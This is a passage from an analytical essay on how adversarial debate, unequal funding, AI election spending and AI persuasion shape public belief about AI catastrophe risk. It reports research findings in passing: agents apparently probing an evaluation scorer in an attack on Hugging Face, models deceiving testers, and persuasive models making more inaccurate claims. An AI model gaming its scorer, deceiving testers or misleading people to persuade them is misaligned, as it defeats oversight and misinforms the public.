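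Suppose five findings support a prediction of catastrophe by 6, 1, −1, −2 and −2 points, an average of 0.4. An audience that hears only the strongest finding from each camp, 6 and −2, and takes the midpoint will estimate 2, well above the average, because of one unusual result. But if findings are spread evenly over a range, the midpoint of the two extremes is usually a better guide to the centre than the average.

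In Kim's model of litigants deciding whether to collect information, only one side searches if both would find the same evidence. Similarly, when both camps in the AI risk debate can run the same public tests on the same AI model, either may leave the work to the other.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, found that the better procedure depends on who holds the information. Adversarial procedure does better when the opponent has some clue about a hidden fact and so knows what to ask. When one side alone knows the fact and the other has no clue, a questioning judge does better. Most of the public dispute over AI companies' internal tests resembles the second situation. Pre-trial discovery exists partly to give the uninformed side in a lawsuit those clues, but no similar process lets critics of an AI company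 demand its records just because they disagree with it.

### A court for scientific disputes

In the 1970s, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz tried to bring adversarial procedure to arguments about science and technology. A presidential task force took up his idea of a "science court" in 1976. Banks (1980), in a history of the proposal, describes its judges as impartial scientists from neighboring fields, who would understand the evidence but have no stake in the argument. A case manager for each side would present claims of fact, and the opposing experts could challenge them through something like cross-examination. Unchallenged claims would stand, and the judges would give their opinion on the rest.

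*Science Court Experiment*, a summary of the plan, explains that the court would make no policy recommendations, so that nonscientists could decide with the facts in front of them. In one early version, the judges could also report that the evidence was inconclusive and say whether more research might settle the question.

Supporters planned a series of trial cases, but the court never became an institution. Minnesota came close in 1977, when its governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line that farmers were resisting. The two sides never agreed on its terms. Scientists could have testified about whether the line harmed health, but the farmers also objected to the line crossing their land and doubted that anybody needed it.

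Critics raised the same difficulty about the whole proposal. People who argue over a technology disagree about values as well as facts, and whoever frames the factual question has already decided part of the dispute. Damaska draws a similar distinction using the example of a driver accused of manslaughter. A claim about the car's speed can be true or false, but whether the driver was careless enough to be guilty is a judgment about a standard. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier later returned to the idea of a science court because of the poor state of forensic evidence, and used psychological experiments to look for a version people would accept.

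A science court could still be useful on AI risk. Suppose Aaron Scher's case manager submitted his claim about how likely AI researchers think extinction is. A skeptical case manager would object that the survey question covered more than extinction, and the two might agree to use the question's exact wording. Nobody can yet check whether the researchers' forecast is right, so the judges would probably have to report that the evidence on it is inconclusive.

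### Neutral investigators of AI risk

Parts of an inquisitorial system for AI already exist. For the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a large international group of experts reviews the research. Like the science court, the report makes no policy recommendations. But Bengio has warned that AI may cause a catastrophe, and Fuller's worry about an investigator who starts with a theory applies to him as much as it would to a skeptical chair. Readers have some protection against this if the report shows where its contributors disagree.

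Government bodies such as AISI can run their own tests, so they depend less on what the camps choose to publish. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This helps with the question Mounk and Kaplan left open, because an audience should weigh an attack by agents chasing a better score differently from one by agents trying to seize power. But METR can't order a company to hand over its records, so an investigation like this needs the company's cooperation.

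A developer that argues its case to a neutral body with no opponent present is like the lone partisan in Lind and colleagues' mixed pairs, where evenly balanced facts reached the judge as a 60–40 split. A safety case, an idea from industries such as nuclear power, is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It addresses this problem partly by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Shin's reasoning supports this, because the developer usually knows most about its own model. But the reviewer must be able to check the evidence and be willing to say no, and someone should be assigned to look for what the developer left out.

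AI companies have promised to give outsiders more access, but as of early October 2026, these commitments all depend on the companies keeping their word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but answer to an outside organization. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

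Embedded evaluators would help most where critics still bear the burden of proof. Suppose again that 95% of models are safe and that developers release any model that nobody has proved dangerous. If access to the company's records raised the critic's chance of finding proof from 20% to 60%, dangerous releases would fall from 4% to 2% of all models. This benefit depends on the evaluators being free to publish what they find, since the public learns nothing new if the company can stop them.

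## When one side has more money

A larger budget, like access to a company's records, helps a critic find more evidence. In the ten-findings example, budgets didn't matter because each camp had already found everything in its favour. In practice, camps have to pay for researchers and computing time, and one may have far more money than the other.

Money affects what an audience believes by paying for search, which turns up new findings, and for repetition, which presents known findings again. Only search adds evidence, because a listener who hears a finding a second time already knows it.

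### Missing findings and repeated ones

Suppose the skeptics can afford to make only one of their four findings, while the concerned camp shows all six of its own. A naive audience ends with odds of 32:9, a belief of 78%, instead of the 31% it would reach with all ten findings. If instead the concerned camp can afford only two of its six findings and the skeptics show all four, the odds are 1:36 and the belief is about 3%. Neither camp has hidden anything, and their opposed interests don't correct the mistake, because an opponent can only disclose a finding that somebody has made.

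Now suppose both camps have found everything, but the concerned camp also pays to present its six findings to the audience a second time, in new articles by other writers. If the audience recognises the repeats, its belief stays at 31%, but if it takes them for new findings, it doubles the odds six more times and its belief rises to 97%. Repetition can therefore mislead people even more than a shortage of findings. But a careful listener can trace each claim to its source and count it once, whereas she can do nothing about an experiment that nobody ran.

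The size of the poorer camp's budget matters, as well as the gap between the two budgets. Suppose each $1 million a camp spends uncovers, on average, half of the remaining findings that favour its side. If each camp gets exactly this average, a naive audience ends up as follows.

| Concerned camp spends | Skeptical camp spends | Findings shown by each | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 3 and 2 | 18% |
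| $5 million | $1 million | 5.8 and 2 | 61% |
| $1 million | $5 million | 3 and 3.9 | 6% |
| $50 million | $10 million | 6 and 4 | 31% |

The concerned camp outspends the skeptics by five to one in the second and last rows. The gap does great damage when the skeptics have $1 million and none when they have $10 million, because the larger budget lets them find almost everything there is to find. Equal budgets don't guarantee a good result, as the first row shows. A donor who wanted the audience in the second row to be better informed should pay for the skeptics' search, since more money for the concerned camp would mostly buy repetition.

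### Silence from a rich camp and from a poor one

A sophisticated audience can correct for some of this if it knows who could afford to look for evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence for a claim exists. If it exists, a well-funded camp would find it 80% of the time and would show it. If the camp says nothing, either the evidence doesn't exist (50%) or it exists and the camp missed it (0.5 × 0.2 = 10%). The camp's silence therefore lowers the chance that the evidence exists from 50% to 10/60, or about 17%.

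A poor camp that would find the evidence only 20% of the time will usually be silent even if the evidence exists. If the evidence has a 50% chance of existing, the chance that it exists and the camp missed it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The camp would also be silent in the 50% of cases where there is no evidence, so after silence the chance that the evidence exists is 40/90, or about 44%. Silence from the poor camp should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, while silence from the rich camp is a good reason to drop the claim.

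The same reasoning works for the ten findings. Suppose the audience has seen the concerned camp's six and only one of the skeptics' four, and knows that three more exist. It believes that the concerned camp would have found 90% of whatever favoured it, and the skeptics only 20%. To double or halve the odds, a finding must have a 2/3 chance of favouring the concerned camp in a world heading for catastrophe, and a 1/3 chance in any other world. The probability that a finding goes missing is therefore:

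- 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.8, or about 33%, in a world heading for catastrophe
- 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.8, or about 57%, in any other world

Each missing finding multiplies the odds by 33/57, or about 0.59. Three of them lower the odds from 32:9 to about 6.5:9, and the belief from 78% to 42%. That is still too high, but much closer to 31%.

The audience's idea of the two budgets determines this correction, so a wrong idea can make matters worse.

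| What the audience thinks each camp would find | Effect of each missing finding on the odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp 90%, skeptics 20% | × 0.59 | 42% |
| Both camps the same share | × 1 | 78% |
| Concerned camp 20%, skeptics 90% | × 1.7 | 95% |

An audience that thinks the camps have equal means learns nothing from the missing findings, so it reaches the same conclusion as the naive audience. An audience that mistakes the poorer camp for the richer one assumes that the missing findings favour the concerned camp, and would have done better to ignore them. Few people would do the arithmetic anyway. The receivers in Sheth's experiment faced a much simpler problem and still made little more than half of the correction they should have made.

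### Why the truth may be cheaper to support

A naive audience may do better than these examples suggest, because the side that is right can usually find favorable evidence more easily. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a lawsuit in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and shows the jury only some of it. The jury starts out biased and wrongly treats what it sees as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

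Two selective cases can add up to a fair sample, as in this simplified lawsuit. Suppose a developer and a critic are competing for $64,000 in a dispute over whether an AI model is safe. Both can run tests for $1,000 each, and each test has a 75% chance of supporting the side that is right and a 25% chance of supporting the other side. Each side shows only the results that help it, and its share of the money equals its share of all the results shown.

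Both sides then do best by running 12 tests. The side that is right gets 9 favourable results on average, and the other gets 3. The jury sees 12 results, and 75% of them favour the right side, the same proportion as in a random sample. Both sides leave out their unfavourable results, but the wrong side has more of them. Each favourable result costs the wrong side $4,000 on average and the right side $1,333.

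The wrong side needs more than three times as much money as the right side to show more results. If it has twice as much, it still reduces the right side's share of the results from 75% to 60%. A money advantage matters more when tests distinguish the two sides less clearly, as the last column shows for tests that succeed 55% of the time for the right side and 45% for the wrong one.

| Wrong side's budget, compared with the right side's | Share of results for the right side (tests at 75% and 25%) | Share of results for the right side (tests at 55% and 45%) |
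|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 55% |
| Twice as large | 60% | 38% |
| Three times as large | 50% | 29% |
| Five times as large | 38% | 20% |

With the weaker tests, the wrong side takes the lead once it has about a quarter more money. The ten-findings example comes in between. Each finding there favours the right side two times out of three, so the wrong side would need more than twice the budget to take the lead. A dispute that anyone could settle with a simple measurement is fairly safe from a rich opponent. Most evidence about a future catastrophe is indirect, so the dispute over AI risk is probably closer to the last column.

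The reply also assumes that a search costs both sides the same. A developer can test its own unreleased model on the day it finishes training, while a critic may first have to build a weaker substitute. If that makes the critic's tests five times as expensive, a critic who is right can still show fewer results than the developer, even with an equal budget and clearer tests. Both sides also have to take part. A critic who can't pay for a single test, or who expects the developer to bury the result under many others, may produce nothing, and the jury then sees only one case.

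### What a richer rival does

*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, uses a model and an experiment to study two adversaries who can pay to gather public evidence about an unknown fact, each trying to influence the same decision-maker. In the model, when searching becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less evidence. The other gathers more instead of easing off, which adds to the first one's disadvantage.

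Intuitively, a favourable result helps a side more when its opponent can't afford to answer it. Suppose the concerned camp pays for a new test and the result raises the audience's belief in the risk. Skeptics with plenty of money may pay for another test, which may lower that belief again. If the skeptics have run out of money, the result stands, so the concerned camp has more reason to pay for the test.

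Subjects in the laboratory behaved much as the theory predicts, searching more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. Brocas and colleagues counted about 15% of choices as mistakes. Subjects kept searching in 39% of the cases where they should have stopped, and stopped in 8% of the cases where they should have kept searching. They became gradually less likely to search around the predicted stopping point, rather than stopping sharply at it, and showed little sign of learning over the experiment's 40 matches. If advocates outside the laboratory also search for too long, some of the evidence that a poor camp can't afford to look for may be found anyway. But the subjects weren't arguing about anything and believed in neither side, so campaigners may make different errors.

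All the evidence in this model is public, which limits what a large budget can achieve. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a catastrophe is 10% likely and weighs each result properly. The concerned camp has unlimited money, publishes the result of every test, and stops as soon as she reaches 50%. It has at most a one in five chance of getting her there. Her belief after the tests must average 10%, because if she expected the evidence to raise it, she should raise it now. Reaching 50% in a fifth of cases already brings the average to 10%, even if her belief falls to zero in the rest. If no catastrophe is coming, the camp's chance is at most one in nine.

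A camp that can hide its failures from a naive audience faces no such limit. Even if no catastrophe is coming, a test like those in the ten-findings example has a one-in-three chance of favouring the concerned camp. About 21 tests would give the camp seven favourable results, and seeing only those seven would raise a naive audience's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 93%. The skeptics could do the same in the opposite direction. A public register of planned tests, with results added later, would remove most of this advantage without changing anyone's budget.

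### The same defendants with different lawyers

Courts offer evidence of how unequal advocates affect real decisions. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five poor murder defendants and gave the rest court-appointed private lawyers. The two groups should therefore have had equally strong cases on average, so a fully informed judge would have treated them alike.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19% compared with appointed lawyers, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. These differences arose even in a procedure designed to protect the weaker side, with a neutral judge, formal rules of evidence and the burden of proof on the prosecution.

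Anderson and Heaton found no difference in the overall number of charges on which courts convicted defendants. The lawyer seems to have made more difference to the most serious questions, such as whether a killing was murder, than to whether the defendant had committed any crime. If so, the lawyer matters most where a court has to judge a fact against a standard, as with Damaska's careless driver.

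The study doesn't show which group got the correct verdicts. Appointed lawyers may have let innocent people go to prison, or public defenders may have helped guilty people avoid it. It doesn't isolate the effect of money either, since the two kinds of lawyer may differ in experience, workload and pay. *How much difference does the lawyer make?* also discloses that Anderson worked as a federal defender at the Defender Association of Philadelphia from 1996 to 2004. Even so, random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor defendants, whose cases may differ in other ways.

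### What the AI groups spend on elections

Election spending is the easiest money in the AI dispute to trace. In the United States, super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, must report what they raise and spend. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's election tracker, lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

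Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its biggest known backer is Anthropic, which has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the nonprofit could not go towards elections. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network.

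The published counts differ on which network spent more. In June, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) used a count by the publication Transformer that also covers other groups on each side. The July figures come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the totals after the vote come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

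| Count | For light regulation | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Citation Needed, July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the vote | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself. By late October, Citation Needed's *Public First* had counted only $23.3 million of its election spending. After the vote, White's tracker put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference probably comes from late spending and from advertising that the tracker leaves out. Libnanews warns against counting the same dollars twice. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out about $52 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which could spend it on advertising.

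The comparison is different for money raised than for money spent. Leading the Future's committees raised $80.8 million. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Meta, which belongs to neither network, put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two further super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). If Meta's money is counted with Leading the Future's, the opponents of strict regulation had raised about $191 million. The other side's known total is about $100 million, even with the second $20 million that Anthropic gave in July.

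The side that spent more did not always win. The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who, Rogelberg writes, promised to pursue the same regulation. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had given $10 million to support Lasher, so neither network's spending explains the result by itself.

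In November, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, and so did 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge calculated. A group that supports a likely winner gains goodwill with a future member of Congress, and perhaps warns other politicians that it can also punish opponents. Neither purpose requires it to change what voters think about AI. Even goodwill is uncertain, since Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him.

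In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Anti-regulation spending had evidently not reassured them. But this doesn't show that Public First's spending had alarmed them, because they had also spent the year reading about data centers and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### The money that pays for search

Hardly any of this election spending paid for new evidence. For example, WYSU (2026) reported that an early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". That is a claim about the drawbacks of regulation, and a voter who accepted it would learn nothing about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The donations affect the full-information belief less than smaller sums that pay for experiments.

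Lobbying more closely matches the one-sided cases in earlier models, because a lobbyist often speaks to an official with no opponent in the room. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes lobbying as the continuation of election spending once the winners take office. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated election groups before the vote.

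Philanthropists pay for part of the independent research on AI safety, and companies pay for their own research. No law requires either to report how much they spent looking for evidence of danger and how much looking for evidence of safety. A listener who wants to draw a conclusion from one side's failure to present evidence therefore has to guess how much that side spent looking for it. Election filings are a poor guide, because a campaign group with $60 million for advertising may have no researchers.

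Company research is also the hardest to assign to a camp. A developer's researchers may find evidence that favours the concerned camp, such as a model deceiving its testers, while the company's sales depend on customers trusting that model. The developer can afford more tests of its own systems than anyone else, and it decides which results to release. A listener should therefore infer more from a developer's silence than from the silence of a small nonprofit that has never had access to the model.

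### Donors with a common interest

The two election networks disagree about regulation, not necessarily about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% may want strict rules because she thinks they would have few downsides, while someone with a p(doom) of 20% may oppose a particular law because he expects it to slow down careful developers more than careless ones. Voters therefore can't work out either network's p(doom) from the candidates it supports.

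Their donors also have much in common. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI" and says tech money largely funds them. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". According to her tracker, critics accuse Anthropic of seeking policies that would benefit its business. Individual donors don't always follow their employers, though. A researcher at Meta's superintelligence lab gave $50,000 to Public First's Republican arm, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), while Meta was funding groups on the other side.

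The disclosure argument requires that, whatever mistake the audience makes, some advocate wants to correct it. Suppose two of the concerned camp's six findings suggest that no safety rule would be enough and that companies should stop building more powerful models. If the audience heard only from groups funded by AI developers, neither side would have much reason to publicise those two findings, because a halt would hurt both sides' donors. The audience would see four findings on each side and stay at 10% instead of rising to 31%.

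The gap can also work against the skeptics. If one of their four findings suggests that AI models are far less capable than their makers claim, it should make people less afraid of extinction, but it would also make customers and investors less interested in AI. If neither network mentions it, the audience ends up at 47%. Developers' money could therefore leave the public too worried or not worried enough, depending on which embarrassing findings exist.

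Commercial rivalry fills part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an obvious interest in showing that the other's models are unsafe, much like the drug companies in Gentzkow and Kamenica's example once each could test the other's product. That rivalry can expose a flaw in one company's model, but it gives neither company a reason to publicise a flaw that all their models share, which is the kind the concerned camp fears most.

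Developers sometimes make arguments that would cost them money, as Amodei did in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Other people also contribute money and arguments to the dispute. Alexander and Pinker can publish essays without a super PAC, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, although both networks' donors want the industry to grow. The condition of opposed interests is more likely to hold when people outside the companies have enough money to search for evidence themselves, rather than only comment on what the companies release.

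Knowing who paid for a result helps a listener guess what the funder may have left out. But if she knows how many other experiments the funder paid for, and she or someone she trusts can check the result, who paid doesn't change how strong the evidence is. For example, a reproducible experiment showing that a model deceives its testers is equally strong evidence whether Anthropic, Meta or a foundation paid for it.

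## When one side is more persuasive or better heard

Evidence is equally strong whoever presents it, but a skilled speaker can make a finding seem stronger than it is. Some people also never hear one of the two cases, however well its advocates argue. Eloquent people often attract more attention, but unequal eloquence and unequal attention are separate problems, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

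### Triplings in place of doublings

Suppose a listener hears accurate reports of all ten findings from the opening example, but the concerned camp's speakers are so persuasive that she triples her odds for each of their six findings instead of doubling them. Her odds end at 3⁶ × (½)⁴ : 9, or about 46:9, which is a belief of 84%.

| What the audience does | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs all ten findings correctly | 4:9 | 31% |
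| Treats the concerned camp's doublings as triplings | 46:9 | 84% |
| Treats the skeptics' halvings as cuts to a third | 0.8:9 | 8% |
| Makes both mistakes | 9:9 | 50% |
| Hears only the concerned camp | 64:9 | 88% |
| Hears only the skeptical camp | 0.06:9 | 0.7% |

When both camps are equally eloquent, their effects partly cancel, but the belief still ends at 50% instead of 31% because exaggerating every finding also exaggerates the concerned camp's lead of two findings. The effects would cancel fully only if each camp had five findings.

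This matters even if the listener is only slightly gullible. If she treated each doubling as a factor of 2.2, which is 10% too high, she would end at 44%, because she repeats the mistake six times.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

A side in a debate used to need eloquent people to make its case well, but language models can now do this cheaply. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

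Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including one that appeals to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

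Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of these claims, using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When the researchers asked a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

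The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across their experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also about 15 true claims instead of five. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers explicitly asked a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

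These models date from May 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could match newer ones at persuasion. The AI's strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Some later had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

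| Persuader | Change in listeners' agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was not statistically significant. But the AI lost its whole lead over them when the researchers limited it to a person's message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

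Across the groups in these experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Making many claims works much like repetition in a one-sided campaign, because listeners respond to how much they hear.

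Neither set of experiments included an opponent, so they show how a lone advocate can affect listeners who hear no rebuttal. They also measured agreement with policies such as a tax or a regulation. A person might agree more strongly that governments should restrict AI without changing her estimate of the danger.

### When both camps have the same machine

If both camps can use an equally persuasive AI, the contest might become fairer, or the audience might just hear more false claims from both. With the ten findings, if listeners can't tell true claims from false ones and give every claim the weight of a real finding, the result depends on how many false claims each side adds.

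| Claims the audience hears | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Six true and three false from the concerned camp, four true from the skeptics | 32:9 | 78% |
| One false claim for every two true ones from each camp | 8:9 | 47% |
| Three extra false claims from each camp | 4:9 | 31% |
| Twenty claims from each camp, whatever the truth | 1:9 | 10% |

Giving the skeptics the same system helps in every case except possibly the one where the audience learns nothing and keeps its starting belief. In Froeb and Kobayashi's lawsuit model, the side that was right could find favourable results at lower cost. A system that writes twenty plausible claims for either side at the same cost removes that advantage.

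An AI can look for errors as quickly as it makes claims, which is a reason for optimism. A person may need an hour to refute a false statistic, but an opponent's AI could find the original source almost at once. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, which supports this view. But their debaters had a strict word limit and a tool that verified quotations, and most public arguments have neither. Listeners also have no more time to read than before, so even a quick correction may reach them too late.

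Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help weaker groups, for example by letting a small charity compete with a rich one. They also warn that the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. That control matters more in the AI dispute than in most others, because the companies would supply advocates to both sides and have a stake in the outcome themselves.

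The advantage also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. A single persuasive conversation about AI risk may therefore change little in the long run, and much depends on how often people hear from each side.

### Who gets heard

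Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does. If one camp moves each listener by 12.9 points and reaches 1,000 people, while another moves each listener by 8.3 points and reaches 10,000, the second has more than six times the total effect. In the 2026 conversations, paid volunteers talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about policy.

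Counting each camp's articles or minutes of airtime doesn't show how well informed the public is. Suppose the media divide their coverage of AI risk equally, but half the public reads only the concerned camp and half reads only the skeptics. The average belief will be 44%, which looks moderate in a poll. But everyone will be at either 88% or 0.7%, more than 30 points from the full-information belief. It would be more informative to survey how many people can state the main argument on each side.

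News coverage also favours evidence from events over evidence from their absence. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 60% chance of happening in any year if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A year with an incident then doubles the odds of catastrophe, and a year without one multiplies them by 40/70, or about 0.57. Over ten years with incidents in four of them, someone who started with a 10% probability of catastrophe and counted every year would end at about 6%. Someone who counted only the years that made the news would end at 64%. Quiet years are evidence for the skeptics, but newspapers don't report them. The focus on events helps the skeptics when a famous prediction of disaster fails, because newspapers report the failure but not the predictions that are still open.

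A side that gets too little attention can't reliably fix this by repeating itself. In experiments with political messages, repetition did not consistently make a message more effective, although it could help when the repeats came close together. When people heard competing messages, the most recent one tended to have the advantage. In another experiment, people who had formed a strong opinion from the first message resisted the opposing one for as long as that opinion came easily to mind. Repeating the opposing message could backfire by reminding them of what they already thought. Waiting longer before presenting the opposing message worked better with them. People with weak opinions were open to it whenever it came.

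Most people hear from the two AI camps months apart, so what they forget matters as well. Suppose a listener remembers all of the case she heard last and half of the one she heard first. If the skeptics spoke last, she remembers three doublings and four halvings and ends at about 5%. If the concerned camp spoke last, she remembers six doublings and two halvings and ends at 64%. Order made no difference in the opening example only because the audience remembered everything.

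### Equal time for unequal cases

Giving both camps the same time in a debate ensures that anyone who attends hears both, but it can misrepresent the evidence. If each camp has time for only four findings, the concerned camp has to leave out two of its six. The audience hears four findings that double the odds and four that halve them, and stays at 10%. If the concerned camp had eight findings and the other camp two, the same limit would leave the audience at 31%, when hearing all ten would have taken it to 88%.

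*Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes how hard it is to let both sides speak without making a small minority of experts look like half of them, a problem journalists call false balance. Climate change is the usual example. Around 97% of climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, but in a 2013 survey only 22% of American adults put the level of agreement above 80%. Suggested reasons for this gap include balanced reporting and organised efforts to make scientists look divided.

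The BBC and other organisations have tried to solve the problem by also reporting the weight of the evidence, for example by adding that most experts agree with one of the two speakers. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested an ideal version of this remedy. Every participant saw the exact percentages of a real panel of leading American economists who agreed with a statement, disagreed with it or were uncertain. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

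Of the economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Although the correct percentages were on the same screen, the two comments made participants see much less agreement on the issues where nearly all the economists agreed. The comments also made participants less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy. They made little difference to how much agreement participants saw where the economists were divided.

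Koehler suggests that people may not discount a comment enough even when they know someone picked it because it was unusual. He also suggests that seeing two positions may lead them to think opinion is evenly split, or that the conflict itself may make them feel that nobody knows. In a similar study with film reviews, the effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. He suspects that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than his short written comments did.

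Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (2022) reported that balanced coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. But participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agree.

Other researchers doubt that such statements achieve much. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of an earlier experiment on consensus messages, cites a partial replication in which the messages did not change beliefs about climate change. It also cites an experiment in which such messages had no effect on support for climate policies and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. These findings are compatible with Koehler's, because he asked what participants thought the experts believed, and people can learn that without changing their own minds.

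### Whether a debate about AI risk is falsely balanced

One view is that the lesson from climate change doesn't apply to AI. Scientists broadly agree about the cause of global warming, but the AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues were divided about the chance of catastrophe. Koehler found little distortion when experts were divided, which suggests that inviting one speaker from each camp gives a roughly fair picture of expert opinion on AI.

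The opposite view is that a debate between the two camps misrepresents even a divided profession. An audience that places itself halfway between Aaron Scher, who expects a catastrophe from superintelligence, and Jerry Kaplan, who dismisses the idea, will put the chance of catastrophe near 50%, far above the survey median of about 10% that Scher cited. Organisers seldom have a reason to invite a researcher who thinks the chance is 10%, because she would make a dull opponent for either man. Koehler's participants had a table showing that about a third of the economists were uncertain about the divisive issues, but a debate audience doesn't see how expert opinion is distributed.

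I find no way to reject either view outright, since they answer different questions.

 

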